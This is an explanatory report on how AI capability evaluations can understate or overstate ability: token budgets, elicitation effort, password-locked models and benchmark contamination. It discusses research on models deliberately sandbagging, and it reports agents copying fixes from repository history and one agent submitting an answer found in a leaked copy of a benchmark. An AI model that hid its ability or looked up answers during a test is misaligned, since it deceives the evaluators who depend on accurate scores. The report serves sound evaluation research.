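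Letting a model submit further answers in the same run raised scores on all five main benchmarks. The gain over the first answer alone ranged from 6.4 points on FrontierMath to 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. HealthBench gained 14.2 points despite its flat curve. Models on HealthBench needed only about three submissions to get most of the benefit, and their answers were short.

Feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmission added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. The team had removed the multiple-choice questions, so the models couldn't find the answer by trying each option. On SWE-Bench Pro, resubmission added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the other benchmarks, feedback had no clear effect on whether a run eventually succeeded.

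McFadyen and colleagues also calculated the effect of dividing the same total budget among ten separate runs and counting a task as solved if any run solved it. At the full budget, this raised the average on HealthBench from 50.1% to 78.4%, treating scores above a set level as successes, and on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6%. It added about 3 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro and 6 on TerminalBench. On those three benchmarks, ten runs did better than one only when the total budget was near the cap, because a run with too few tokens rarely solves the task. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long run.

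Repeated attempts also give a faulty grader more chances to accept a wrong answer. The team checked its grading model on Humanity's Last Exam against two stronger models and found that it had accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers. At worst, that error rate would add half a point to the score over ten attempts.

### Long tasks and time horizons

A token cap affects long tasks first. For 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI compared the time skilled people need with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve the task. Token use rose roughly in proportion to human time, although individual tasks varied a lot. Under a fixed budget, a model can therefore make a full attempt at a one-hour task but run out of tokens partway through a ten-hour one. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than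 30 million tokens.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates using more compute on the same task from using more compute because the task is larger. A model that uses more tokens because it is doing a week's work instead of an hour's hasn't become less efficient.

*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study by AISI and the security company Irregular, found the same problem in its hacking tests. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points to the success rate, so each additional point cost more than the last. A run capped at 50 million tokens still cost only about $10 on average and never more than $60. Most of the expense of such a study comes from repeating many tasks.

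Fewer, shorter runs can provide some of this information. Jorgensen and colleagues could distinguish successive generations of models using 20 runs that each stopped at 1 million tokens, while the full evaluation needed five runs on each of 107 tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens per run. They found it hard to predict which previously unsolved tasks a new model would solve.

Budget caps also affect estimates of how fast AI is improving. AISI tracks progress in hacking with the 80% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* caps the budget at 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over the years. With that cap, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

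AISI later found that a budget of 50 million tokens raised the estimated horizon of the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14. The trend among models released over the previous year also became about 60% steeper, enough to shorten a doubling time of four months to two and a half.

In the formula S = T − u + k + e, the cap increases the elicitation shortfall u. AISI found that newer models gained more from extra computation, so the shortfall grew from one generation to the next and the trend in capped scores understated the models' progress. A constant shortfall would have lowered every score without changing the trend.

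McFadyen and colleagues examined where the newer models' gains came from on the six benchmarks they could analyse this way. The newer models solved more tasks on all six, where a task counted as solved if the model succeeded in at least two runs. They also succeeded more consistently on the tasks they could solve, except on HealthBench. They used fewer tokens per solved task on only four of the six.

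The 14-hour estimate is an extrapolation, because the longest task in AISI's suite takes 12 hours and only six tasks take eight hours or more. AISI kept the cap in its earlier work partly because success rates without it were too high to calculate a horizon. METR similarly treats its estimates above 16 hours as unreliable.

The steeper trend may not hold outside hacking either. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a fellowship project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that scores levelled off in every release period it examined. The largest useful token budget grew over time, but the gain per token showed no consistent trend. McFadyen and colleagues found clearly steeper curves for newer models on the hacking tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but not on the other three benchmarks.

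Models can make good use of far larger budgets than most tests allow. *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research organisation Epoch AI developed with METR, tests whether models can rebuild whole programs without seeing the source code. Its leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens per attempt, while many software benchmarks stop at about $1–10 of computation. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit almost perfectly in 14 hours for $251, though the original code was probably in its training data. Epoch AI thinks the same job would take an engineer without AI 2 to 17 weeks.

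### Do the extra attempts overstate practical ability?

Counting a problem as solved when any submission is correct can credit a model with an answer that nobody could have picked out. A patient who receives five different diagnoses gains little from one being right if nobody can tell which. Oracle feedback gives the model help that many users can't provide, because they would have to know the answer already.

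*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) makes a similar objection to pass@k for agents that operate a computer. The measure works for writing code, because a failed attempt leaves the problem unchanged and the tester can select a working program afterwards. An agent that sends an email to the wrong person can't undo it, so the success rate on a single attempt matters more. Where reliability is important, testers can report pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports both measures. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a pass@5 of almost 100% and a pass^5 of 59%.

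The objection applies more to McFadyen and colleagues' results on Humanity's Last Exam than to their results on FrontierMath. On Humanity's Last Exam, raising the budget added 8.3 points without feedback and 15.5 points with feedback telling the model when it was right. On FrontierMath, the gain was 11.4 points without feedback and 11.9 with it, so feedback made little difference.

Even the lower figures give credit for a correct answer that the model later abandoned. McFadyen and colleagues therefore rescored the runs without feedback, using only the first or the last submission, which they consider arguably closer to real use. Scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell the most on HealthBench, because models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. The team reports no drop on SWE-Bench Pro, where models kept their correct answers. That result must be for the last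 submission, since later submissions had raised the score 12.7 points above that of the first. The team's conclusions about serial and parallel computation held under all three ways of scoring.

Some of the lost points may be recoverable. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the submissions closed much of the gap on some benchmarks. However, METR cites a 2024 study by Bradley Brown and colleagues, which found that majority voting and similar selection methods stopped improving after several hundred samples when no automatic check was available.

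Whether a model should get credit when any one of its submissions is correct depends on who will use it. An attacker can usually tell when a break-in has worked, and a programmer can run the tests, so both can realistically use feedback to try again. For a patient who cannot check the model's advice, the score on its final answer is a better guide.

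## How can an evaluator tell whether enough effort was made?

If a model breaks into a computer on a test whose answers it hasn't seen before, the tester knows that the model can do it. If the model fails, the tester knows only that it failed with these prompts, tools and budget. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, therefore treat test results as lower bounds on ability. They argue that current methods can't produce upper bounds, however thorough the testers are.

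CyberSecEval 2 is a benchmark for finding and exploiting security flaws. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of its buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. With a new scaffold from Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% of them in a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. The original 5% was correct as a lower bound, but it was far below the model's limit.

A failure is still some evidence that the model lacks the ability, and its strength depends on the probability, q, that the test would have brought out the ability if the model had it. If a model without the ability always fails, each failure multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by 1 − q. For testers who start at even odds, one failure with a strong procedure (q = 0.9) lowers the probability that the model has the ability to 9%, while one failure with a weak procedure (q = 0.2) lowers it only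 to 44%.

Kaur (2026) derives a more general formula for safety tests that also covers false alarms in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. With n independent repetitions, the multiplier here becomes (1 − q)ⁿ, so ten failures with the weak procedure would lower the probability to about 10%. Ten runs of one poor prompt would lower it by less because they aren't independent.

### From "it failed" to "it cannot"

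Developers often need to argue that a model can't cause some kind of harm, and the evidence is usually that testers tried to make it do related tasks and failed. The argument needs at least four premises:

1. The testers considered every relevant way of causing the harm.
2. A model that could carry out the harmful task would also succeed on the test tasks.
3. The testers brought out at least as much ability as anyone they are worried about could.
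4. Elicitation methods won't improve much while people rely on the result.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) examines the first three premises and finds that whether testers can support them depends on who might cause the harm. If the concern is human misuse, testers may be able to support all three, because they can consult experts on how attackers work and can have better access to the model than attackers do. A developer can give its testers fine-tuning access and a version of the model without safety training, while giving the public only monitored access. Testers lose that advantage if the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them.

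Even with good access to a model, evaluators can choose test tasks that miss ways an attacker could use it. For example, a model might fail to write an attack program from scratch, but an attacker might still get a working one by having the model adapt a published program, which the test didn't cover.

If the concern is a model acting on its own, the premises are much harder to support. The model might notice a route to harm that no human has thought of, or carry out the harmful task without the skills that the test measures. Testers would also have to get close to the true limit of the model's ability, since there is no human attacker to compare their effort with. Barnett and Thiergart know of no way to show that testers have done this.

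Developers are finding the argument harder to make even for misuse. Zhang (2026) reports in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 extensively but couldn't confidently rule out that it would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. The company warned that ruling out the next level of capability "may soon be difficult or impossible".

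### Experiments with hidden abilities

Testers normally can't check whether they have missed an ability, because they don't know what the model can do. Researchers get around this by training a model to hide an ability they know it has, then trying to recover that ability.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) did this with passwords in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They say that a model exhibits an ability if it performs well on typical prompts for the task, and possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt would make it perform well. A prompt telling a model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French–English dictionary isn't, because it supplies the ability the test is supposed to measure.

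To lock a model, the team trained it on good answers to prompts that contained the password and on a much weaker model's answers to prompts that didn't. In the programming experiment, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters learned to write code about as badly as a model with 1 billion, unless the prompt contained the password. The team then tried to recover the ability without the password.

Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the model's ability on tasks with long answers, such as writing code. The multiple-choice questions of MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains so little information. Demonstrations from one subject often restored performance in others. But poor demonstrations left the model short of its full ability, no matter how many the team used.

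The team also tried reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to grade the model's own answers, not demonstrations. It recovered most of the programming ability but did worse on mathematics, where the locked model imitated a very weak model and so produced few correct answers to reward.

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) made the hidden ability harder to recover. Besides ordinary password-locked models, they built "circuit-broken" ones, trained so that their internal processing is disrupted when the password is missing. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability of both types, but activation steering, which alters a model's internal signals while it runs, did not. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning worked for the circuit-broken models. The researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever testers can use it, and their results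 suggest that combining techniques helps.

A follow-up from November 2026 makes fine-tuning look less dependable. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tried several methods on both types of model, using versions of Mistral with training to follow instructions ("instruct") and without it ("base"). The table shows accuracy after each method, averaged over five trials for the last four.

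| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Five worked examples | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Adding random noise to the weights | 15.6% | 15.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on (LoRA) | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
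| Training selected attention heads | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

On the password-locked models, both kinds of prompting beat both standard forms of fine-tuning by a wide margin, probably because the team used only a few demonstrations, while Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds for multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning was also erratic, and accuracy varied by about 17 points either way between trials when the team trained all the weights of the password-locked base model.

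The last method in the table, which the team developed, trains only some of the model's attention heads, the components that pass information between different parts of a text. The team chose the heads whose connections with related heads weakened most when the model underperformed. This worked fairly consistently, but no method came first on all four models. On the circuit-broken base model, a tester would have measured 27% using only worked examples, or 61% by writing the start of the model's answers.

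Password-locked models can also be unlocked without the correct password. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) describes a technique that inserts the internal state produced by a password into a locked model. The state from a wrong password in the same format restored the ability as fully as the state from the right one. Leaving out the marks around the password reduced the recovery to 60–70%, and part of a password restored part of the ability.

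Abilities that a model fails to show for reasons other than locking may be harder to elicit. Greenblatt and colleagues note that their locked models had practised the hidden skill just before the test, which may have made it easier to elicit. In a small-scale experiment, they found that models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards.

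Demonstrations may also be a poor guide to the approach that works best for a model. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* notes that on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. Training such an agent to copy the experts could make it perform worse. Once a model is better than its demonstrators, they cannot write examples that show its full ability.

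Fine-tuning raises a further difficulty because it changes the model. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) observes that it can expose things that no test of the unchanged model could. If a score jumps after training, the training may have uncovered an ability or taught one. Researchers can settle which happened in a password-locked model by entering the password, but they can't do this with an ordinary model. The distinction hardly matters to a tester worried about attackers who can fine-tune the model themselves, because the attackers would get the ability either way.

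A model might also underperform deliberately without being trained to. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) used locked models to study how testers might deal with this. Prompting was unreliable, but training on one correct demonstration of the task restored full performance in every underperforming model. This training sometimes also improved ordinary models, so a higher score afterward doesn't prove that a model was holding back.

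The most practical use of locked models is to check the testing procedure. In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) suggests trying the procedure on a password-locked model and on an established model whose abilities are already familiar. If a team recovers the hidden ability in nine locked models out of ten, it has a rough estimate of q. That estimate is probably too high for a real model, whose abilities may be harder to reach than those behind a password.

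### Matching the effort to the user

Nobody can show that a model has reached its absolute limit, but testers can try at least as hard as the people whose use is in question. For human users, Redwood Research treats this as a comparison of labour and skill. Suppose a developer hires 100 full-time contractors to try to get dangerous help from a model. They probably outnumber all the lone terrorists who might try the same thing, and each is probably more skilled, so if the contractors fail, lone terrorists would probably fail too. The comparison is much less reassuring about a state that has its own laboratories and whose abilities are largely secret.

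Zhang proposes that testers describe the attacker before they begin, much as medical researchers register a plan for a trial. The description covers the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Testers can then use a different level of effort when the attacker is a graduate student with a month and a laptop than when it is a well-funded group.

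Developers' policies are usually less specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework 75% for linking its elicitation effort to the resources of likely attackers. The framework lost marks because it didn't specify those resources or how much computing power the developer would use for fine-tuning.

A serious weakness of user-matched effort is that users get better methods after the test is over. The contractors may outperform any lone attacker, but Redwood Research doubts that a developer could assemble a team to stand in for the whole machine-learning research community. Once that community publishes a better scaffold, a lone attacker can download it. A test that matched attackers well in January may fall short by June, even if neither the model nor the attackers' own skill has changed.

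Redwood Research proposes forecasting improvements and repeating the tests as methods advance. This works only if the developer still controls the model and can add safeguards or withdraw access when a new result is worrying. If anyone can download the model's weights, the developer can't recall the copies, so testers have to allow for future methods before release. They have little basis for deciding how much improvement to allow for.

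### Prompts that fit the test too well

Effort can also make a score too high. Suppose a team writes 20 equally good prompts, each of which gives the model a 50% chance of solving each item. The team tries all 20 on the same 100 items and reports the best score.

Each prompt's score has a standard error of 5 points. The highest of 20 independent results is, on average, about 1.87 standard errors above the mean of 50%, so the team can expect to report about 59%. There is a 98% chance that at least one prompt scores 55% or more. The team will think it has found a prompt that adds 9 points, but that prompt should score about 50% on 100 new items.

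The effect is a little smaller on most real benchmarks, because some items are easy or hard with every prompt. If difficulty ranges evenly from items the model never solves to items it always solves, the expected gain from luck falls from about 9 points to 7.6. Adding items also reduces the expected gain, to about 3 points with 1,000 items of equal difficulty.

The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of items and measure the score on another. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommended in 2026 that testers divide a benchmark into three sets with no items in common:

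- a few exploratory items, perhaps two to five, for trying things out and reading the answers closely
- a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the items, for choosing prompts and settings
- an evaluation set, typically the remaining 20–30%, for the reported score

Testers shouldn't look at the evaluation set until they have finished tuning. If they see a disappointing score and go back to adjust the prompt, they are tuning on the evaluation set.

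The network calls these percentages a rule of thumb, because the number of items matters more than the proportion. On a benchmark of 100 items, a 25% evaluation set has only 25 items, and a score of 70% on it has a margin of error of about 18 points. This score avoids the bias from tuning but is too imprecise to give much idea of how good the model is. On a benchmark of 10,000 items, 1,000 may be plenty for tuning, which leaves 9,000 for evaluation and a margin of about 1 point. A 20% evaluation set would have only 2,000 items and a margin of about 2 points.

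Splitting the tasks into a tuning set and an evaluation set shows overfitting but doesn't necessarily fix it. METR advises testers to be suspicious if the score is much higher on the tuning set than on the evaluation set, especially if the model fails in different ways on the two. A harness with many special rules for the tuning tasks may do worse on new tasks than a plain one, which would make the final score too low. METR suggests also testing a version with less tuning to see whether the extra tuning hurt performance.

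### When to stop

One natural rule is to stop when more effort no longer raises the score. The plateau test for token budgets applies this rule to computing power, and a team could also apply it to the number of prompts tried or days worked. A plateau is good evidence that more of the same work won't help, but it provides little evidence about whether a different approach would. For example, a team could have refined the original CyberSecEval 2 prompts for GPT-4 Turbo until the score stopped rising, and still not have thought of the scaffold that raised it from 5% to 71%.

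Reading the failed attempts can give an earlier warning, and METR's guidelines build a stopping rule on it. They divide failures into three types:

- Spurious failures have an easy fix that should work on any task. The harness may have cut off the instructions, for instance, or the model may have refused.
- Real failures have no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical idea.
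- Tradeoffs have a fix that could cause trouble elsewhere. A model that checks every step may run out of tokens, but telling it to hurry could make it careless on other tasks.

The team works through the failures on its development tasks (METR's term for a tuning set). It can stop once it has dealt with every spurious failure and all the other major types of failure. If new types keep appearing, it needs to deal with only the five most important causes of those other failures. In the final test, it still corrects spurious failures, by rerunning the task or counting it as a success, but does not correct real ones.

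METR describes these recommendations as informed guesses that it hasn't tested experimentally. Its *autonomy evals guide* estimates that a small, experienced team could do the work within a month. The guide also warns that the result depends on sorting the failures correctly. The score will be too high if the team treats a real failure as spurious, and too low if it overlooks an easy fix.

Another possible rule is to stop when independent teams agree. METR recommends asking a second team to try to improve substantially on the first team's score. If it can't, that is better evidence of sufficient effort than the first team's own opinion, particularly if the second team has different tools and ideas. Two teams that start from the same published harness may get the same score because both inherit its weaknesses. A second team also roughly doubles the cost, so this check makes most sense where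 a missed ability would be very dangerous.

Testers can also declare a fixed budget in advance and stop when it runs out. METR does this for the final test, where each task has a set token budget and number of runs, and a team can do the same for staff time and fine-tuning. This matters because testers often have a stake in the result. A developer that wants to release a model has a reason to stop as soon as a dangerous-capability test comes out low, while one that wants to advertise the model has a reason to continue until the score looks impressive. A declared budget also makes results easier to compare. However, the budget may be far too low, and no one can tell that from the score alone.

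A fixed budget is usually enough for comparing products, as long as every model gets the same one, but a safety team needs to know whether the score was still rising when the budget ran out. In 2024, METR had about ten days to test OpenAI's o1 models. Small changes to the scaffold were still producing large gains, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable, so METR concluded that it couldn't confidently set an upper bound on what the models could do.

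## How do test answers reach a model?

Even with the right prompts, tools and budget, a test can give a misleading score if the model has access to the answers. The answer key may have leaked, the model may have learned the answers from the documents the test was based on, or it may look them up while taking the test.

Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, list the main ways test questions get into training data. Web crawlers copy the benchmark's own files. Blog posts, teaching materials and published solutions repeat its questions. Fine-tuning data may contain similar questions and answers, and a developer may add test items on purpose to get a higher score. Reddy and Karmakar searched the web for 513 MMLU questions and found 13.8% of them with their answers. Crawlers could easily have collected those questions, though this doesn't show that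 any particular model learned from them.

Researchers also leak test questions when they test closed models through web interfaces, where developers could collect the questions. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Simone Balloccu and colleagues that researchers had exposed 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets this way.

### Five routes to one answer

Angulo and colleagues sort contamination into direct, derivative, temporal, distributional and acquired types. A fuller version of the earlier gene example shows how they differ. In 2023, a researcher reads several reports on patients with an unexplained illness, some of which mention mutations in a gene called G. The researcher writes a test item with a description of the symptoms and a list of ten genes, from which the model must pick the one that causes the illness. In 2025, a laboratory proves that G causes the illness.

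The researcher wants to know whether a model can identify the cause from early evidence. A model that can't do this might still answer G for any of these reasons:

- Direct: The training data included the item and its answer, perhaps in translation or in different words.
- Derivative: The researcher kept the item secret, but the training data included the patient reports, and the model remembers that they connected these symptoms with G.
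- Temporal: The training data included the laboratory's 2025 paper.
- Distributional: The training data included thousands of similar questions whose wrong options came from unrelated illnesses. The model learned to eliminate such options without considering the evidence.
- Acquired: The model found the answer during the test, on the web or in a file that the tester had left within reach.

These types can look alike, so Angulo and colleagues give rules for separating them. Contamination is acquired if the information arrived during the test, even if it came from a database compiled years earlier. Under this rule, some cases that look temporal are acquired. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, by El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, examines tests in which a model "forecasts" events that have already happened, using a search engine set to hide later pages. On Google, the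 retrieved pages still revealed the answer to 41% of the questions. These pages described later events, but the model received them through a search, so no change to its training data would have kept them out.

Contamination that occurs in training is direct if keeping the test item secret would have prevented it. Otherwise, it is derivative if the training data included the material behind the item, temporal if the data included news of a later event that settled the answer, and distributional if the data included only other items of the same kind.

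Each type can occur despite the usual defence against the one before it. Keeping a test secret prevents direct contamination, but its sources may be public. If the tester avoids public sources, a later discovery may still reveal the answer. Questions still open at the training cutoff avoid that problem but may follow a familiar template. And a model with web access can find the answer to even an original item if somebody has posted it. The scheme is new, and two outside coders who applied it to published evaluations often disagreed about whether acquired contamination was possible in a given test.

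### Is practice a form of contamination?

It is debatable whether the distributional type belongs on the list, because getting better at a kind of problem through practice is normally called learning. A student who has solved a thousand algebra problems and then solves a new one hasn't cheated. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt nearly closed the gap between older and newer models by giving the older ones practice material, and the same doubt applies to that material.

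Angulo and colleagues concede part of this. They say that the direct, derivative and temporal types inflate a score, while the distributional type changes what the score measures and is hard to distinguish from a badly designed test. They propose testing how far the learning extends. Before scoring, the tester chooses changes that shouldn't matter to anyone with the ability, such as new names, different numbers or an irrelevant extra sentence, and then reports scores on both the original and the altered items. A drop on the altered items larger than chance would produce is evidence, though not proof, that the model relied on a familiar pattern.

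In the earlier formula, the target ability T applies to a range of similar items. If that range covers only items built on one template, a model that has mastered the template has the ability, and the inflation k is zero. If the range also covers the altered items, the model's T is lower and its score on the original items is inflated. So the disagreement is largely about how broad an ability the tester claims to have measured.

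### What models remembered of SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented case of contamination is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from public Python projects. OpenAI created it in 2024 with software engineers who reviewed 1,699 tasks from an older set. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company investigated whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures.

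Every task comes from a problem that the project's programmers have already fixed. Their fix, called the gold patch, and the tests the grader runs are both public. The model isn't given either during a run, but its training data may have included both.

OpenAI first became suspicious of its own models after GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them came from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The task's tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that such a parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and Django did introduce it in version 4.1. OpenAI concluded that the model had information from the release notes. This is derivative contamination under the rules above, because the release notes would have been online even if nobody had made a benchmark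 from Django.

To see how common such knowledge was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question the chat version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests. GPT-5 had 15 turns to draw out details, and could vary its instructions, its questions and the opening words of the other model's reply. A judge model rated how much new information about the task each turn had revealed, on a scale from "none" to "strong". For cases rated "strong", another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the examples they published.

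All three models reproduced details of some tasks:

- GPT-5.2 received a task ID and part of a sentence from the description. It wrote out the condition that the gold patch adds to a Django login function, including a check for a missing password that the hint hadn't mentioned.
- Claude Opus 4.5 received an ID and the topic of a change to Astropy, an astronomy library. It named the right file and function and quoted the four lines of code that the patch changed, along with the comment above them.
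- Gemini 3 Flash received only an ID. It gave details of the task description and reproduced the patch, down to the line numbers.

These examples vary in strength. OpenAI says GPT-5.2 produced the exact gold patch, but the model put the new condition a few lines too early. The Astropy patch deleted the lines Claude quoted. Those lines were in the public library before the fix, so Claude could have known them without seeing the fix. The Gemini example is the most convincing because the prompt gave so little information. But the ID includes the project's name and the number of the original code change, so Gemini may have learned the patch from GitHub rather than from a copy of the benchmark.

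The probe shows that the models had seen some of the tasks or their solutions, but not how many points this added to their scores. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 tasks produced strong evidence. A model that recalls a patch after 15 turns of prompting may not recall it while fixing the bug, and might have fixed the bug without it. A model that can't quote any of the patch may still benefit from vaguely remembering a parameter's name.

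The 31 near-impossible tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, but the inflation could be smaller or larger than that, because GPT-5.2 may have guessed some of the required details and memory may have helped it on other tasks. OpenAI's claim that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure is plausible, but this evidence isn't enough to establish it. Rescoring models without the suspect tasks is a more direct approach, and *BenchChecker* (2026) reports that it lowers leading scores by up to 11.8% in relative terms.

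*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026), a later experiment, provides the counts that OpenAI left out. Models received the task ID and a few details from the issue, but not the project's code. Every model showed signs of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks and could recall parts of the patch or the tests on more than 18%. The 18% figure is safer to rely on, because the 65% figure appears to include tasks on which a model only named the right file, which a programmer familiar with the project could sometimes guess.

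### How faulty tests reward memory

In the same investigation, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. In another 26, they checked for features that the description never mentioned. The other seven had miscellaneous problems.

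For example, the tests for one task import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the description, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails. Another task comes from a change that fixed three bugs in SymPy, a mathematics library. The description covers only one, but the tests check all three.

These faults cause tests to reject correct work whether or not a model has seen the benchmark, so they are a different problem from contamination. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) recommends checking for the two problems separately, because a brand-new task can have poor tests, and a task's solution can be in the training data even if its tests are good.

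The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were hard for o3. Those 82 tasks are 16.4% of the whole benchmark, and there may be more like them among the 362 that OpenAI didn't audit. If nobody could solve those 82 without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be 83.6%. The record of 80.9% was already close to that.

Faulty tests and exposure to the answers compounded each other's effect on scores. A model with no exposure to the original fix is unlikely to choose the name `get_annotation`, but a model that has memorized the fix can use that name and pass. Suppose two models are equally good at programming, and each solves 90% of the 418 tasks outside the faulty group. The first has had no exposure to the benchmark or its sources and solves none of the 82 faulty tasks, so it scores 75.2%. The second has memorized the hidden requirements of 31 faulty tasks and solves those,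 so it scores 81.4%. A buyer would see a six-point lead. Repairing the tests would remove this lead even if the second model still had the original answers memorized, provided that both models could solve the repaired tasks equally well.

Newer models have shown similar behaviour. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes an experiment with two models from the Chinese company Moonshot on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks. While solving the tasks normally, Kimi K3.1 Pro came up with possible hidden requirements on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. The numbers are small, and some of the requirements may have been guesses, but a rise of this size between two versions is hard to attribute to chance.

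### How SWE-bench Pro has held up

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) had described this benchmark as "contamination-resistant", with code that models had not yet seen. OpenAI's probe partly supported this claim. It found fewer and milder cases of contamination than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete patch.

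The best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% at the benchmark's launch in September 2025 to 80.3% eight months later, and OpenAI carried out another audit. Its report, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Investigator agents and a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, while a panel of engineers identified 249. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. The audit didn't include a new test for contamination, but models can still benefit from memory on some of the faulty tasks, as before. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable as written, in some cases because the tests required the exact class names from the original fix.

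Agents could also look up the solutions. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), reports that agents could search the project's stored history for the fix or download the corrected code from GitHub. CAIS hid the history and blocked GitHub in its own tests, but warned that other copies of the benchmark might still have both loopholes. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June 2026 because some models had copied fixes from the history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

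*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), released in October, repairs or retires 480 of the 731 tasks and marks every solution in a clean environment. The leading systems now solve almost all the tasks. The new version stops models looking up answers during the test, but its fixes were public before the developers trained those systems, so the models may still remember them. Some developers try to account for this memorisation when they report scores. *SWE Atlas* (2026) notes that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it screened SWE-bench Verified, Pro and Multilingual for signs of memorisation and left the flagged tasks out of its headline figures.

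Models therefore seem to have memorised less of SWE-bench Pro than of the benchmark it replaced, although the only direct comparison used models from late 2025. Its more obvious failures were poor tests and solutions that agents could access.

### Looking up the answers

A model that copies a fix from the project's history gets the answer during the test, so this can happen even on a benchmark released after the model finished training.

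Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, measured how often AI agents find copies of a benchmark while searching the web. They tested three Perplexity search agents on Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They counted a question as contaminated if an agent retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face, a site where people share models and datasets. The rate was about 3.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, 1% on SimpleQA and 2–4% on GPQA. In one case, an agent worked out an answer, found a different one in an uploaded copy of the test, and submitted the uploaded answer instead.

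On Humanity's Last Exam, two of the agents were more accurate on contaminated questions than on the rest, one by over 10 points and the other by over 20. The contaminated questions may just have been easier, so Han and colleagues reran them with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%. These questions made up only 3.4% of the exam, so the effect on the total score was at most about half a point, but that can be enough to change the order of closely matched models.

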